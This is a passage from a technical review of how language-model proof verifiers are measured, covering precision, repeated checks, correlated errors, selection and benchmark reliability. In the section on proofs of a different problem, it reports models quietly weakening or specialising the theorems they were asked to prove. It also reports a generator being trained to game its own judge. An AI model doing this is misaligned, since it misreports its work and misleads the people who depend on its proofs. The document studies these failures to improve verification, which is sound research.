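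Auditing only the accepted proofs takes much less reading. If experts check 59 accepted proofs and find them all correct, precision is at least 95% with 95% confidence. At a base rate of 2%, getting 59 acceptances would take over 3,000 candidates, but the experts wouldn't have to read the rejected ones. However, the result holds only for that generator and mix of problems, whereas a measured f can be combined with any base rate, as long as the wrong proofs are similar.

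The best evidence of this kind on research mathematics comes from *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes and checks proofs for open problems contributed by mathematicians. Running on GPT-5.5, the system's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. This result measures precision, although the paper calls it a false-positive rate of zero, and it supports a lower bound on precision of about 84%. That bound is optimistic because the 17 proofs probably come from the few projects that the system solved. The result is still impressive, given that over 90% of the candidates failed.

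### A strong verifier on problems it should reject

Mahdavi and colleagues ran into the base-rate problem when they tried to automate their grading. They used GPT-OSS with various selection methods to produce 24 proofs for each of the two hardest problems on the 2025 USAMO, Problems 5 and 6. They then asked GPT-5 to grade the 48 proofs, all of which were wrong.

GPT-5 accepted seven of the 48 incorrect proofs. Its accuracy was therefore 41 out of 48, or 85.4% (the paper misprints this as 87.2%), but its precision was zero. Its false acceptance rate was 14.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 27%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the proofs covered only two problems. If 2% of the proofs in another set were correct, and GPT-5 accepted all of those and 14.6% of the rest, only about 12% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

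The test is small but informative. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the generator, so the errors were not obviously too hard for it to detect. Neither taking a majority of five judgements nor adding a reference solution to the prompt fixed the problem. If GPT-5 had accepted each wrong proof only occasionally, the majority vote should have removed most of the wrong acceptances, so it evidently accepted some of these proofs most of the time. A selection process had already chosen some of the 48 proofs, so those may also have been more persuasive than ordinary wrong proofs.

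### Requiring every check to pass

The all-accept rule rejects a proof if any check reports a flaw. It works better than majority voting when a flaw is easy to miss. Suppose each check has a one-in-three chance of finding a proof's flaw. After nine independent checks, a majority vote would accept the proof 86% of the time, while the all-accept rule would accept it less than 3% of the time.

If k checks are independent, the rule replaces f with f^k and t with t^k. For ProofVerifier's derived rates, eight checks would lower f from 0.43 to about 0.001 and t from 0.90 to 0.43. The verifier would reject more than half of the correct proofs, but if 10% of proofs are correct, its precision would rise from 19% to 98%. This gain is why the eight-pass verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* is attractive. *MaxProof* applies much the same idea by using the lowest of four marks.

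The rule becomes stricter as the number of checks increases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the rule on both contest and research-level proofs, notes that another check can add objections but never remove them. More checks therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs.

The name "pessimistic verification" comes from Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Others had already used repeated checks inside larger systems, and this paper tested the rule on its own. It compares three versions:

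- The *simple* version checks the whole proof several times.
- The *vertical* version cuts the proof into short chunks and checks each one, with the rest of the proof as context.
- The *progressive* version checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

On the olympiad proofs of IMO-GradingBench, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the wrong ones (the second figure is derived from the paper's summary score). The progressive version, which runs at most seven checks, accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and 18.4% of the wrong ones. If 10% of candidate proofs are correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from about 23% with a single check to 34% with the progressive version. This improvement is much smaller than the calculation for independent checks would suggest. Majority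 voting had almost no effect.

The progressive version is also much cheaper than repeating whole-proof checks. The paper's summary score, *balanced F1*, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. For GPT-5-mini, one check scored 0.78 at about 0.6 cents per proof, twelve whole-proof checks scored 0.87 at about 7.1 cents, and the progressive version scored 0.85 at about 1.4 cents.

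To score 0.87, the twelve checks together must have accepted at least 77% of the correct proofs, even if they caught every wrong one. Twelve independent checks that each accept 92% of correct proofs would together accept only about 38%. The checks must therefore have repeatedly rejected the same few correct proofs.

Some of those few proofs were actually incorrect. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the benchmark labels correct but GPT-5 rejected under the progressive version. They found a critical error in nine, a minor error in another nine, and a baseless objection in only two. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. So the raw figures overstate how often strictness makes a strong verifier wrongly reject a proof, but they are nearly right for a weak one. The review covered only rejected proofs, so it can't show how many wrong proofs both the annotators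 and the verifier accepted.

They also used the rule in a repair loop on IMO 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview both writing and checking the proofs. The model scored 13 out of 42 when asked directly, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks and 22 with progressive checking, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve checks. Four of the five points separating the two checking methods come from one problem, and both methods lowered the score on Problem 5 from 6 to 4. One set of six proofs per method is too little to establish which kind of checking guides repairs better.

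### Errors that the checks share

Independence fails because t and f are averages over proofs that differ greatly. A check may almost always catch an arithmetic slip but almost never catch a missing case that seems obvious. Repeated checks therefore eliminate proofs with arithmetic slips but leave those with that kind of missing case.

The effect on precision is severe even when such proofs are rare. Suppose that a certain share of wrong proofs pass every check, that the other wrong proofs pass at whatever rate keeps the overall f at 0.43, and that errors on correct proofs are independent. After eight checks:

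| Wrong proofs that always pass | False acceptance rate | Precision at 10% base rate | Precision at 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 98% | 88% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 81% | 44% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 49% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 19% | 4% |

A single check would give the same results in all four cases. In the last case, eight checks leave precision unchanged and reject more than half of the correct proofs.

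Using different models as checkers helps only if different proofs fool them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, states the difficulty as an inequality. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let q_i(s) be the chance that judge i accepts it. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then, averaging over wrong answers,

average of q_1(s) × ... × q_N(s) ≥ (average of q_1(s)) × ... × (average of q_N(s)).

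The right side is the false acceptance rate calculated by assuming the judges err independently. The left side is the actual rate if the judges share only their response to plausibility. Any other similarity between them raises the actual rate further.

To measure the difference in practice, Zhou had three models judge programs without running them. The models accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the wrong programs. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong program about 7% of the time, but they did so 16.4% of the time, or about one in six. Two of the models were from the same family, which may explain part of the overlap.

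The proof verifiers in the previous section show signs of the same problem seen with programs and final answers. Under the all-accept rule, the general release of NVIDIA's Nemotron model accepted 31.6% of wrong proofs. If its eight checks were independent, each would have to accept about 87% of wrong proofs to produce that rate. It is more likely that certain wrong proofs passed nearly every time.

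Training a generator against a verifier can make it produce more of the errors that the verifier misses. Zhou trained a model on grade-school word problems to give answers that it would judge correct, suppressing its reasoning so that most answers would be wrong. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of models from three families, which had played no part in the training and all had to agree, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The same problem could affect proof systems such as *DeepSeekMath-V2*, whose generator learned from the verifier's scores, although its developers tried to keep the verifier reliable by checking its criticisms.

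Repeated checks can share the same error, and unit tests are the extreme case. Zhang points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so running it again provides no new information. A language model's verdicts vary between runs, so repeating the check may look more useful than it is.

The most promising response is to use different kinds of checks. The verifier in *QED* first compares the theorem proved with the one requested, looks up every cited result, and confirms that the subgoals together prove the theorem. A separate line-by-line check runs only if the proof passes. An and colleagues adopted this structure after finding that a single check of everything missed critical problems. They also found that a model checking its own proofs in a separate call tended to miss subtle flaws. Yet GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs in the run where experts agreed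 with all 17 of the verifier's acceptances. This suggests that dividing up the checks can compensate for having a model check its own proofs, but no comparison on the same proofs isolates the effect.

### Selection looks for the verifier's mistakes

As the worked examples of best-of-k selection showed, each extra candidate is another chance to draw a wrong proof that the verifier scores highly. The resulting problem is called *reward overoptimisation*. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it by treating one reward model's scores as the true scores and training other reward models to imitate it. As they selected or trained more strongly for an imitation's score, that score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

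Even without training, letting a judge choose among more candidates can widen the gap between its approval rate and the true success rate. Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself, while hidden unit tests determined which ones worked. With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% worked. When it chose from all 16, it approved about 88% of the chosen programs, but 29% worked. The gap grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points.

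Much of that widening comes from choosing among accepted candidates, since a lenient judge will nearly always accept at least one of 16. This doesn't explain why selection helped so little. When the same judge was tested on single programs, about 46% of those it accepted worked, so one might have expected a similar share of the chosen programs to work. Probably, as with *LeanPRM*, the judge accepted many good programs for easy problems but could barely tell good programs from bad ones for the same problem.

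Zhou found no improvement, whereas Gao and colleagues found a decline. A user who sees only the verifier's scores can't distinguish the two cases, because the scores rise in both. A high score on the winner of a large search is weaker evidence of correctness than the same score on a proof drawn at random.

The errors that fool a verifier can be honest mistakes rather than deliberate tricks. In Zhang's experiments with leaky test suites, wrong programs that earned a reward during training had already appeared among the untrained model's samples, and they looked like honest attempts. A selector can therefore choose a wrong proof simply by picking a sample whose errors the verifier misses.

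A stronger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the problem in Zhou's test but did not remove it. On the same programs, the difference was 37.8 points, and it fell to 22.7 when the judge had to commit to its own solution before assessing the candidate. Committing first made the results slightly worse for the original small judge, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method was far more effective on word problems, where the judge could compare its numerical answer with the candidate's, and it cut false acceptances from 71.9% to 1.2%. Proofs can't be compared this way because two correct proofs can be entirely different, and Zhou leaves open how to extend the method to work of this kind.

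### Search that throws away good attempts

When a verifier guides the writing step by step, a single error can also rule out many correct proofs, because a search that drops a partial proof loses every proof that could have continued from it. A best-of-k selector that misjudges one proof can still choose from the others. Suppose that at each of 14 steps there is a 5% chance that the search drops every partial proof that could still succeed. The search then finishes with a correct proof less than half the time, even if plain sampling from the generator would eventually have produced one.

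Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this with two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. They compared the *coverage* of verifier-guided beam search, meaning the oracle ceiling for its finished solutions, with that of the same number of independent attempts. The verifier either judged whether each step was correct or estimated the chance of reaching the right answer.

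Search was clearly better when it produced only one solution. On GSM8K, with the step verifier, it led by over 20 percentage points. That lead had disappeared by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, search with the other verifier fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The deficit generally grew with problem difficulty. For one model with this verifier, it was 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest, where guidance would be most valuable.

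Yu and colleagues examined failed searches to find the cause. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had at some point held viable partial solutions but discarded them all. Some of these may have counted as viable only by luck, since a flawed solution can still end in the right number. But the verifier was evidently a larger obstacle than the generator. Giving the verifier more partial solutions to choose from brought little improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

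Coverage overstates the case for plain sampling when someone wants a single proof. A set of 32 solutions that includes a correct one is useful only if something can pick it out, and the verifier that would have to do so is the one that made the mistakes. When the system returns only one solution, coverage is the same as the success rate, and search beat plain sampling in that case. The finding matters more for systems that pass many finished proofs to a better judge, such as an expert or a formal checker, because they may do better with independent attempts than with attempts shaped by a weak verifier.

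### Correct proofs of a different problem

A proof can contain no false step and still fail because it proves something other than the required statement, such as a special case. One 2025 USAMO problem involves showing that the sum of the kth powers of C(n,0), ..., C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1 when k is even. The following argument is correct but covers only the case where n + 1 is a prime p. Each C(p − 1, i) leaves the same remainder as (−1)^i on division by p, so its kth power leaves remainder 1, since k is even. There are p terms, so their sum is divisible by p.

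Every line of this argument is valid, but it covers only those n for which n + 1 is prime, and the problem is about all n. A verifier that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones will find no error. It may well score this proof above an attempt at the general case that has a visible gap, because the easier problem allows a cleaner argument. If the generator produces proofs that substitute an easier problem, selection from many candidates will tend to pick them.

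An and colleagues observed models altering the theorems they were asked to prove in research problems. A model might change a quantifier, strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove a special case, and then present the result as the original theorem. They describe these cases but don't count them, so it is unclear how common they are. They consider this a form of reward hacking, in which the model produces what will pass as a valid proof instead of solving the task.

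*QED* addresses this by comparing the original problem, word by word, with the claim the proof actually establishes, before checking any of the mathematics. Any discrepancy is an automatic failure. This should catch a theorem the model has openly restated in a weaker form. A restriction introduced halfway through the proof, such as a remark that n + 1 "may be taken to be prime", is harder to catch because the verifier must follow the argument to find out what has been proved.

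## How is a verifier's accuracy measured, and can the scores be believed?

Researchers measure a verifier's error rates by running it on proofs that already have labels. How well the resulting score predicts the verifier's ability to select good proofs depends on how the score is calculated, which proofs are used and how reliable their labels are.

### What the scores reward

A quick way to compare the common scores is to work out what a verifier would get without reading anything. Suppose 30% of the proofs in a test are correct:

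| Score | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 46% | 0% |
| Balanced F1 | 0% | 0% |
| Exact step-label accuracy | 30% | near 0% |

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and the true acceptance rate. Like precision, it depends on the base rate, so a lenient verifier can get a fairly high F1 when most of the proofs are correct. Balanced F1 replaces precision with the share of wrong proofs rejected, so it is low whenever the verifier does badly on either correct or wrong proofs.

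When a paper gives both the balanced accuracy A and the balanced F1 F, a reader can recover the two rates behind them:

A ± √(A(A − F)).

In *Hard2Verify*, for example, Llama 3.3 70B has a balanced accuracy of 54.3% and a balanced F1 of 18.4% on individual steps. Together, these scores imply that it judged one type of step, correct or incorrect, with 98% accuracy and the other with 10%. Weak models in that test labelled nearly every step as correct, so Llama evidently accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught 10% of the incorrect ones. A model that was almost guessing could have the same balanced accuracy.

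Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to precision. Claude Fable 5.1 has a balanced accuracy of 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench. A verifier with that score could accept every correct proof and 29% of the wrong ones, and if 10% of the proofs were correct, its precision would be 28%. Another verifier with the same score could accept 71% of the correct proofs and none of the wrong ones. Its precision would be 100%, so it would be safe to rely on, unlike the first.

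*Exact step-label accuracy*, the main score in *LeanPRM*, is the share of proofs for which the verifier labels every step correctly. Since every step after the first error counts as incorrect, the verifier has to find where a wrong proof first fails. Finding that step is useful for repair, but selection doesn't require it. A verifier that rejects a wrong proof at step 6 instead of step 5 gets no credit, although a selector would still have correctly rejected the proof. Half the proofs in LeanPRM-Bench are correct, so a verifier that accepts everything would score 50%. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.2%.

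How well selection works depends on whether the verifier ranks correct proofs above wrong proofs of the same problem. These five scores don't measure that directly, because they pool proofs from different problems. Best-of-k experiments measure it directly, but they require several graded proofs of each problem.

### Marks out of 7

A verifier that gives marks needs other measures. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* compares models' marks with experts' marks on its collection, ProofBench. It reports the average size of the error, the average signed error (which shows whether a model marks generously or harshly), the share of marks within one point of the expert's, and a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the share of proof pairs that the model and the expert rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

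Tau is the relevant measure for selection, because a grader that adds a point to every mark has a larger average error but chooses the same proofs. The measures can also disagree in practice. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3 was off by an average of 0.96 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.34, yet Gemini had the slightly higher tau (0.53 against 0.50). The mean of five o3 marks orders proofs better than the median does, but it was within a point of the expert's mark only 69.7% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the median. Rounding explains some of this difference, since a mean of 5.8 is more than a point away from an expert's mark of 7, while a median of 6 is within a point.

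Small differences in tau on ProofBench mean little because each problem has only three proofs, and so only three pairs to order. Each of the three proofs also comes from a different model, so a grader could raise its tau by preferring the style of the strongest model.

The experts' marks are uncertain. For the 41% of proofs marked by more than one expert, the marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts used marking schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and considered about 85% of them reasonable. The models being tested received the same schemes. When the developers gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its accuracy fell, even though the experts had not followed the original schemes rigidly. Some of the measured agreement between the models and the experts therefore comes from using the same schemes.

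The main argument for marks is that a yes-or-no verdict treats an adequate proof and an excellent one alike. The conference poster for the same work describes a proof of IMO 2025 Problem 4 that an expert gave 6 points. The grader using marks also gave it 6, treating the fault as a minor arithmetic slip. The yes-or-no grader rejected it because of an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. Rejection suits a reader who plans to cite the proof as it stands, but not one who is willing to repair it.

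This difference in purpose helps explain why Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for marks when they counted a proof as a success only if it scored at least 6 points.

A verifier that gives marks can also make serious mistakes. The ProofBench developers read 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's mark had repeatedly differed from the expert's by at least two points. ProofGrader tended to give too many points to proofs that resembled the marking scheme or used advanced methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors, such as a broken reduction to a simpler case, as minor gaps. These mistakes are dangerous when marks are used to select a proof, because they move wrong proofs up the ranking.

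### The main tests

| Test | Size | Who wrote the proofs | Who graded them | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, 292 proofs held back for testing | six models | 13 judges with olympiad experience | worth at least 5 points out of 7 |
| ProofBench | 435 proofs of 145 problems | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | five experts with contest experience | marks from 0 to 7 |
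| *Hard2Verify* | 200 solutions to 80 problems, 1,860 steps | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | mostly people with graduate training in mathematics | every step true and justified |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 proofs of 30 problems | language models | human graders, four grades | full marks, as *LeanPRM* uses it |
| LeanPRM-Bench | 200 proofs of 200 theorems | Claude models | Lean, with a model reviewing the result | Lean accepts the paired formal proof |
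| *AdvancedMathBench* | 888 proofs | several models | experts with PhD-level training | no error marked by the experts |

The differences in the last column make scores hard to compare across tests. The IMO proof with 6 points would probably pass in the Open Proof Corpus, but it would fail in IMO-GradingBench as *LeanPRM* uses it. The same leniency can therefore raise a verifier's score on one test and lower it on another.

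*Hard2Verify* is among the strictest benchmarks. A step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect, and a claim gets no credit if it rests on something the solution doesn't justify. The labelling took over 500 hours and included three rounds of review. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

### Recent scores

The scores below come from *LeanPRM*, published in October 2026. They are averages of three runs, and newer models may do better.

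| Verifier | IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | *Hard2Verify*, balanced accuracy on whole solutions | LeanPRM-Bench, exact step-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 81.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| LeanPRM verifier, 4 billion parameters | 66.4% | 72.8% | 74.7% |

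A year earlier, *Hard2Verify* reported 89.7% for GPT-5 on whole solutions, higher than any of the newer models in the table. This probably doesn't mean verifiers have got worse, because the two projects used different prompts and 200 solutions are too few to make a four-point difference reliable.

A verifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge 429 ProofBench proofs with several prompts. It accepted 78.5% of the correct proofs, with a precision of 73.6%, when given the prompt written for the Open Proof Corpus, but only 26.2% of the correct proofs, with a precision of 95.0%, when given the stricter prompt from Huang and Yang's repair loop. An error rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and has to be measured again if the prompt changes.

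LeanPRM-Bench ranks the models differently from the other two tests. On LeanPRM-Bench, the small verifier comes within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trails by almost 17 points on IMO-GradingBench. The verifier was trained on the same kind of labels that LeanPRM-Bench uses, so some of its success there must come from fitting the labelling convention.

All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. One of these proofs has 19 steps and should end by finding two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero, but it stops after defining S as the sum of some coefficients. The label from Lean marks this last step as "incorrect", but all four models accepted every step. They missed a real failure, because the theorem remains unproved, even though the last step itself contains nothing false.

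Other labels in the test are probably wrong. In the audit of *LeanPRM*'s training data, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps (43%) to be sound in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error. If the first step Lean flagged were also sound in 43% of the 100 LeanPRM-Bench proofs labelled incorrect, a perfect verifier would score only about 78%.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

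Most tests give a verifier full credit for rejecting a wrong proof, even if its reason is bad. *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, also grades the verifier's explanation. Its problems come from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a Chinese student contest and textbooks, so they cover much more advanced mathematics than the olympiad tests.

The experts read each proof in full and distinguished *fatal* errors, which break the argument, from *recoverable* ones, which a small correction would fix. One problem asks for a variational argument that a circle has the smallest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof shows that any curve at which the perimeter is stationary must be a circle and concludes that the circle is the minimum. The experts marked a sign-convention slip in step 5 as recoverable. They marked step 9 as fatal because the proof never shows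 that a minimum exists. A verifier that rejected this proof because of the sign slip would reach the correct verdict without basing it on the fatal error.

GPT-OSS-120B compares each verifier's explanation with the experts' notes. It gives 1 for a full match, 0.75 if the verifier finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds minor false complaints, 0.5 if the verdict is right but the explanation matches poorly, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. Its grades agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. This grading is easier than checking a proof because the prompt includes the experts' answer.

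| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

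The paper calls the verdict-only score "Rough F1". When reasons count, GPT-5.5's score on wrong proofs falls from 73.3 to 55.1. Dividing the second number by the first shows that its rejections scored 0.75 on average. It could get that average by always finding the fatal error and missing something minor, or by giving perfect explanations half the time and poor ones the other half. The drop therefore doesn't mean that it rejected 18% of the wrong proofs for bad reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer wrong proofs, but its rejections scored about 0.92 on average, so its objections were usually sound.

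For choosing among finished proofs, a verifier's verdict matters more than its reasons. The reasons matter for repairing a proof, and they also indicate whether a verifier with a good rejection rate is actually checking the mathematics.

GPT-5.5's mistakes also show how much a verifier's score depends on the grading standard. It rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as conventional omissions or notation. Yet the instructions for grading explanations count a proof as incorrect even if its only fault is recoverable, so a verifier also loses credit for forgiving a small slip. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 99 had errors of reasoning or incomplete structure. It often failed to notice incomplete arguments in others' proofs, although it rarely left arguments incomplete in its own.

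A model's skill at writing proofs is still a useful guide to how well it rejects wrong ones. Across 11 models tested on 31 shared problems, those that wrote more correct proofs also rejected more wrong proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer correct ones (correlation −0.49). That may be a good tradeoff for a user with many candidate proofs.

### Training a verifier for the test

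The developers also trained their own verifier, starting from Intern-S2-Preview, an open 35-billion-parameter model. They tested each stage on 94 proofs held out of training:

| Version | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
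| With more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With all eight checks required to pass | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Adding correct proofs to the training data produced the largest gain. The developers had sent experts the proofs most likely to contain hidden errors, so most of the labelled proofs were wrong and the verifier learned to reject too often. They then had models repair wrong proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. The share of correct proofs that the verifier accepted rose by almost 25 percentage points.

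Requiring a proof to pass all eight checks had a much smaller effect than it would have had if the checks were independent. If each check independently accepted 81.4% of the correct proofs, only 19% would pass all eight, but 79.4% did. The trained verifier usually gives the same proof the same verdict each time, so the seven checks after the first add little information.

The final percentages are consistent with a test set of 34 correct and 60 wrong proofs, of which the verifier judged 27 and 51 correctly. If so, the 82.1 scored by the verifier in *AdvancedMathBench*, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5, is a lead of eight or nine proofs. Rewarding good reasons as well as correct verdicts accounts for a gain of about three proofs. The lead is encouraging for a much smaller open model, but these counts are too small to establish how much each part of the method contributes.

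The comparison may also favour the trained verifier. Its prompt includes a reference solution, which other models don't get on the benchmark, and it checks each proof eight times. The fairer score to compare with a single check by GPT-5.5 is probably 79.1.

The choice of proofs also probably makes the test understate how often the all-accept rule fails. The developers had Intern-S2-Preview check each candidate proof repeatedly and kept the ones on which its verdicts varied. This removes easy cases, but it should also remove wrong proofs that the model accepted every time, which the all-accept rule would wrongly pass.

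### The word "triangle"

A test set can contain clues that have nothing to do with the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues looked for them in the 292 test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus. They trained a small neural network on *embeddings* (lists of numbers that summarise a text) of each problem and proof. They also wrote a rule that needs no training. It answers "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it answers "correct" if there is a separator line of three dashes and "incorrect" if there isn't.

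| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human judges, as estimated | 90.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on the corpus | 83.8% |
| Small classifier on embeddings | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| "Triangle" rule | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% |

The clues come from imbalances in the collection. Models often get geometry wrong, so guessing "incorrect" for triangle problems is usually right. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote more correct proofs than the others and often separated sections with dashes, so dashes became a sign of correctness.

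However, the rule scores only a point higher than rejecting every proof, which would score 64% because, according to Dekoninck and colleagues, only 36% of the test proofs are correct. Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53.2% without explaining it, but it is close to the 53.9% expected from randomly labeling each proof correct with 36% probability. The classifier is stronger evidence because it beats rejecting every proof by about 11 points.

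These clues help little with selection. The candidates all answer the same problem, so the word "triangle" doesn't distinguish them, and if one model wrote them all, its formatting habits won't help much either. A verifier that relies on such clues can therefore score well on the test but choose almost at random when selecting proofs.

Label noise causes the opposite error by making strong verifiers look worse. The 90.4% in the table is how often two judges agreed, which corresponds to an error rate of about 5% for each judge. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and the verifier's errors are unrelated to the judges'. A verifier with measured accuracy m then has true accuracy

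(m − e) / (1 − 2e).

If 5% of the labels are wrong (e = 5%), GPT-5's measured accuracy of 90.8% becomes about 95% after correction. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the collection is too noisy for testing or training the strongest verifiers. The 5% error rate supports their concern, because even a perfect verifier would score only about 95% against these labels. The correction may also overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because models and people may overlook the same errors.

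### A balanced test

Mahdavi and colleagues propose adding a test in which a verifier can't predict whether a solution's answer is right from the problem or from which model wrote the solution. They took 19 hard contest problems with integer answers and had two models write solutions. For each problem, they used equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. A verifier that guesses from the topic, the model's style or both will be right half the time. They measure precision, which here is the share of accepted solutions that have the right answer.

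The test revealed a weakness in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier that they had trained on the Open Proof Corpus. On recent contest proofs, training raised its precision from 22.9% to 54.0% while it still accepted nearly all the correct ones. On the balanced test, precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Training had made the verifier much stricter but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures imply that its acceptance rate fell from 67% to 17% for solutions with right answers and from 44% to 10% for those with wrong ones.

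Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier had learned to notice features such as missing justifications rather than to check the mathematics. The test results are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it. Some of the extra rejections could be correct, since a solution with the right answer may still contain a bad argument. The acceptances are clearer errors, because a solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake. The balanced test is therefore a useful addition to human-graded proofs, but it cannot replace them.

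### What 29 problems can show

Even with perfect labels, chance can strongly affect scores on a small test. In the ProofGrader selection experiment, each of the 29 problems is worth 3.4 percentage points, and two selectors can differ in success only on the 14 problems that have a correct candidate proof.

Suppose one selector succeeds on five problems where the other fails, and never the reverse. Two equally good selectors would produce a result at least this lopsided about 6% of the time. With six problems the chance falls to 3%, below the usual 5% threshold. The smallest statistically significant lead is therefore 21 points, and that is enough only if the selector never fails where the other succeeds. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged eight runs, which reduces randomness from the models' judgements but not from the choice of problems.

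The 60-problem selection test from the Open Proof Corpus is better but still small. Dekoninck and colleagues found that comparing proofs in pairs beat scoring them separately by about 10 points, or six problems. If pairwise comparison succeeded on six problems where separate scoring failed, and the reverse never happened, chance is an unlikely explanation. If those counts were eleven and five, equally good methods would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time. The same pattern appeared on a set of 134 problems, which makes the result more credible, at least for o4-mini, the judge they used.

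Detecting a real difference of five points takes far more problems. If one method wins on 10% of problems, the other wins on 5%, and they tie on the rest, it takes about 470 problems to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Grading more proofs of the same problems helps less than one might expect, because a verifier that misjudges one proof of a problem will often misjudge the others. With N proofs, m per problem and a correlation ρ between errors on the same problem, the test is worth about

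N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent proofs. IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 proofs, about 33 per problem. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 240, and a balanced accuracy near 85% is uncertain by about five points either way. *LeanPRM* gives Claude Fable 5.1's score as 85.4% with a spread of 0.8, but that spread covers only repeated runs on the same proofs. The order of the four commercial models could easily change on another 30 problems. Spreading the 1,000 proofs over 250 problems, four to each, would make them worth about 770.

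## Does a verifier stay accurate on new problems, styles and provers?

A verifier's error rate, however precisely measured, applies only to the kind of proofs it was tested on. The proofs it checks in use can differ from those in four ways. The problems may be new but of a familiar kind, like next year's olympiad. The writing style may change while the mathematics stays the same. A different generator, often a stronger one, may write the proofs. Or the mathematics itself may be new, as when a verifier trained on contest problems checks a research result. The evidence is best for new contest problems and much thinner for the other three changes.

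### New contest problems

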